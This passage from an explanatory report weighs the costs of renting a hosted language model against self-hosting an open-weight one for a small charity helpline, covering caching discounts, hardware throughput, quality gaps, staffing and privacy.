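Discounts for repeated text, however, make self-hosting much harder to justify on cost. Amazon charges 3 cents per million tokens for text that its system has recently processed and stored. If nine tenths of the text qualified, the Ergo bill would fall from £18,500 to about £4,300 a year, and self-hosting would need more than ten million conversations to be cheaper. OpenAI's discount would also raise the break-even point against GPT-6.2 Sol.

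The small model looks more affordable, and two chips could probably handle the current traffic. The service needs an average of only 30 tokens of output a second, while Cai and colleagues got 971 a second from one chip running a very small model on 64 requests at once. A model larger than theirs would be slower, though, and the chip also has to read the 4,500 tokens sent with each request. Quality is a bigger concern. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on another general index, while the best that fits on one server scored ten points below. The service could accept the larger gap only if the small model did well on the service's crisis tests.

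Staffing may be the hardest part of running an open-weight model at a charity. A half-time engineer cannot be on call every night, and the rest of the team may not know how to restart a model. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named computing costs as a challenge of using open models, 24% maintenance, and 23% the difficulty of deploying or running them. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Most of those developers probably had more technical help than a small helpline does.

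Privacy could justify the extra cost for a larger organisation. A hospital group that already runs its own servers could keep patients' messages on them and share the engineer's time among several services. The support service would do better to rent an open-weight model that several companies host, and to download the same version in case they all drop it. Even Ergo, at 626 gigabytes, would fit on an ordinary external disk.
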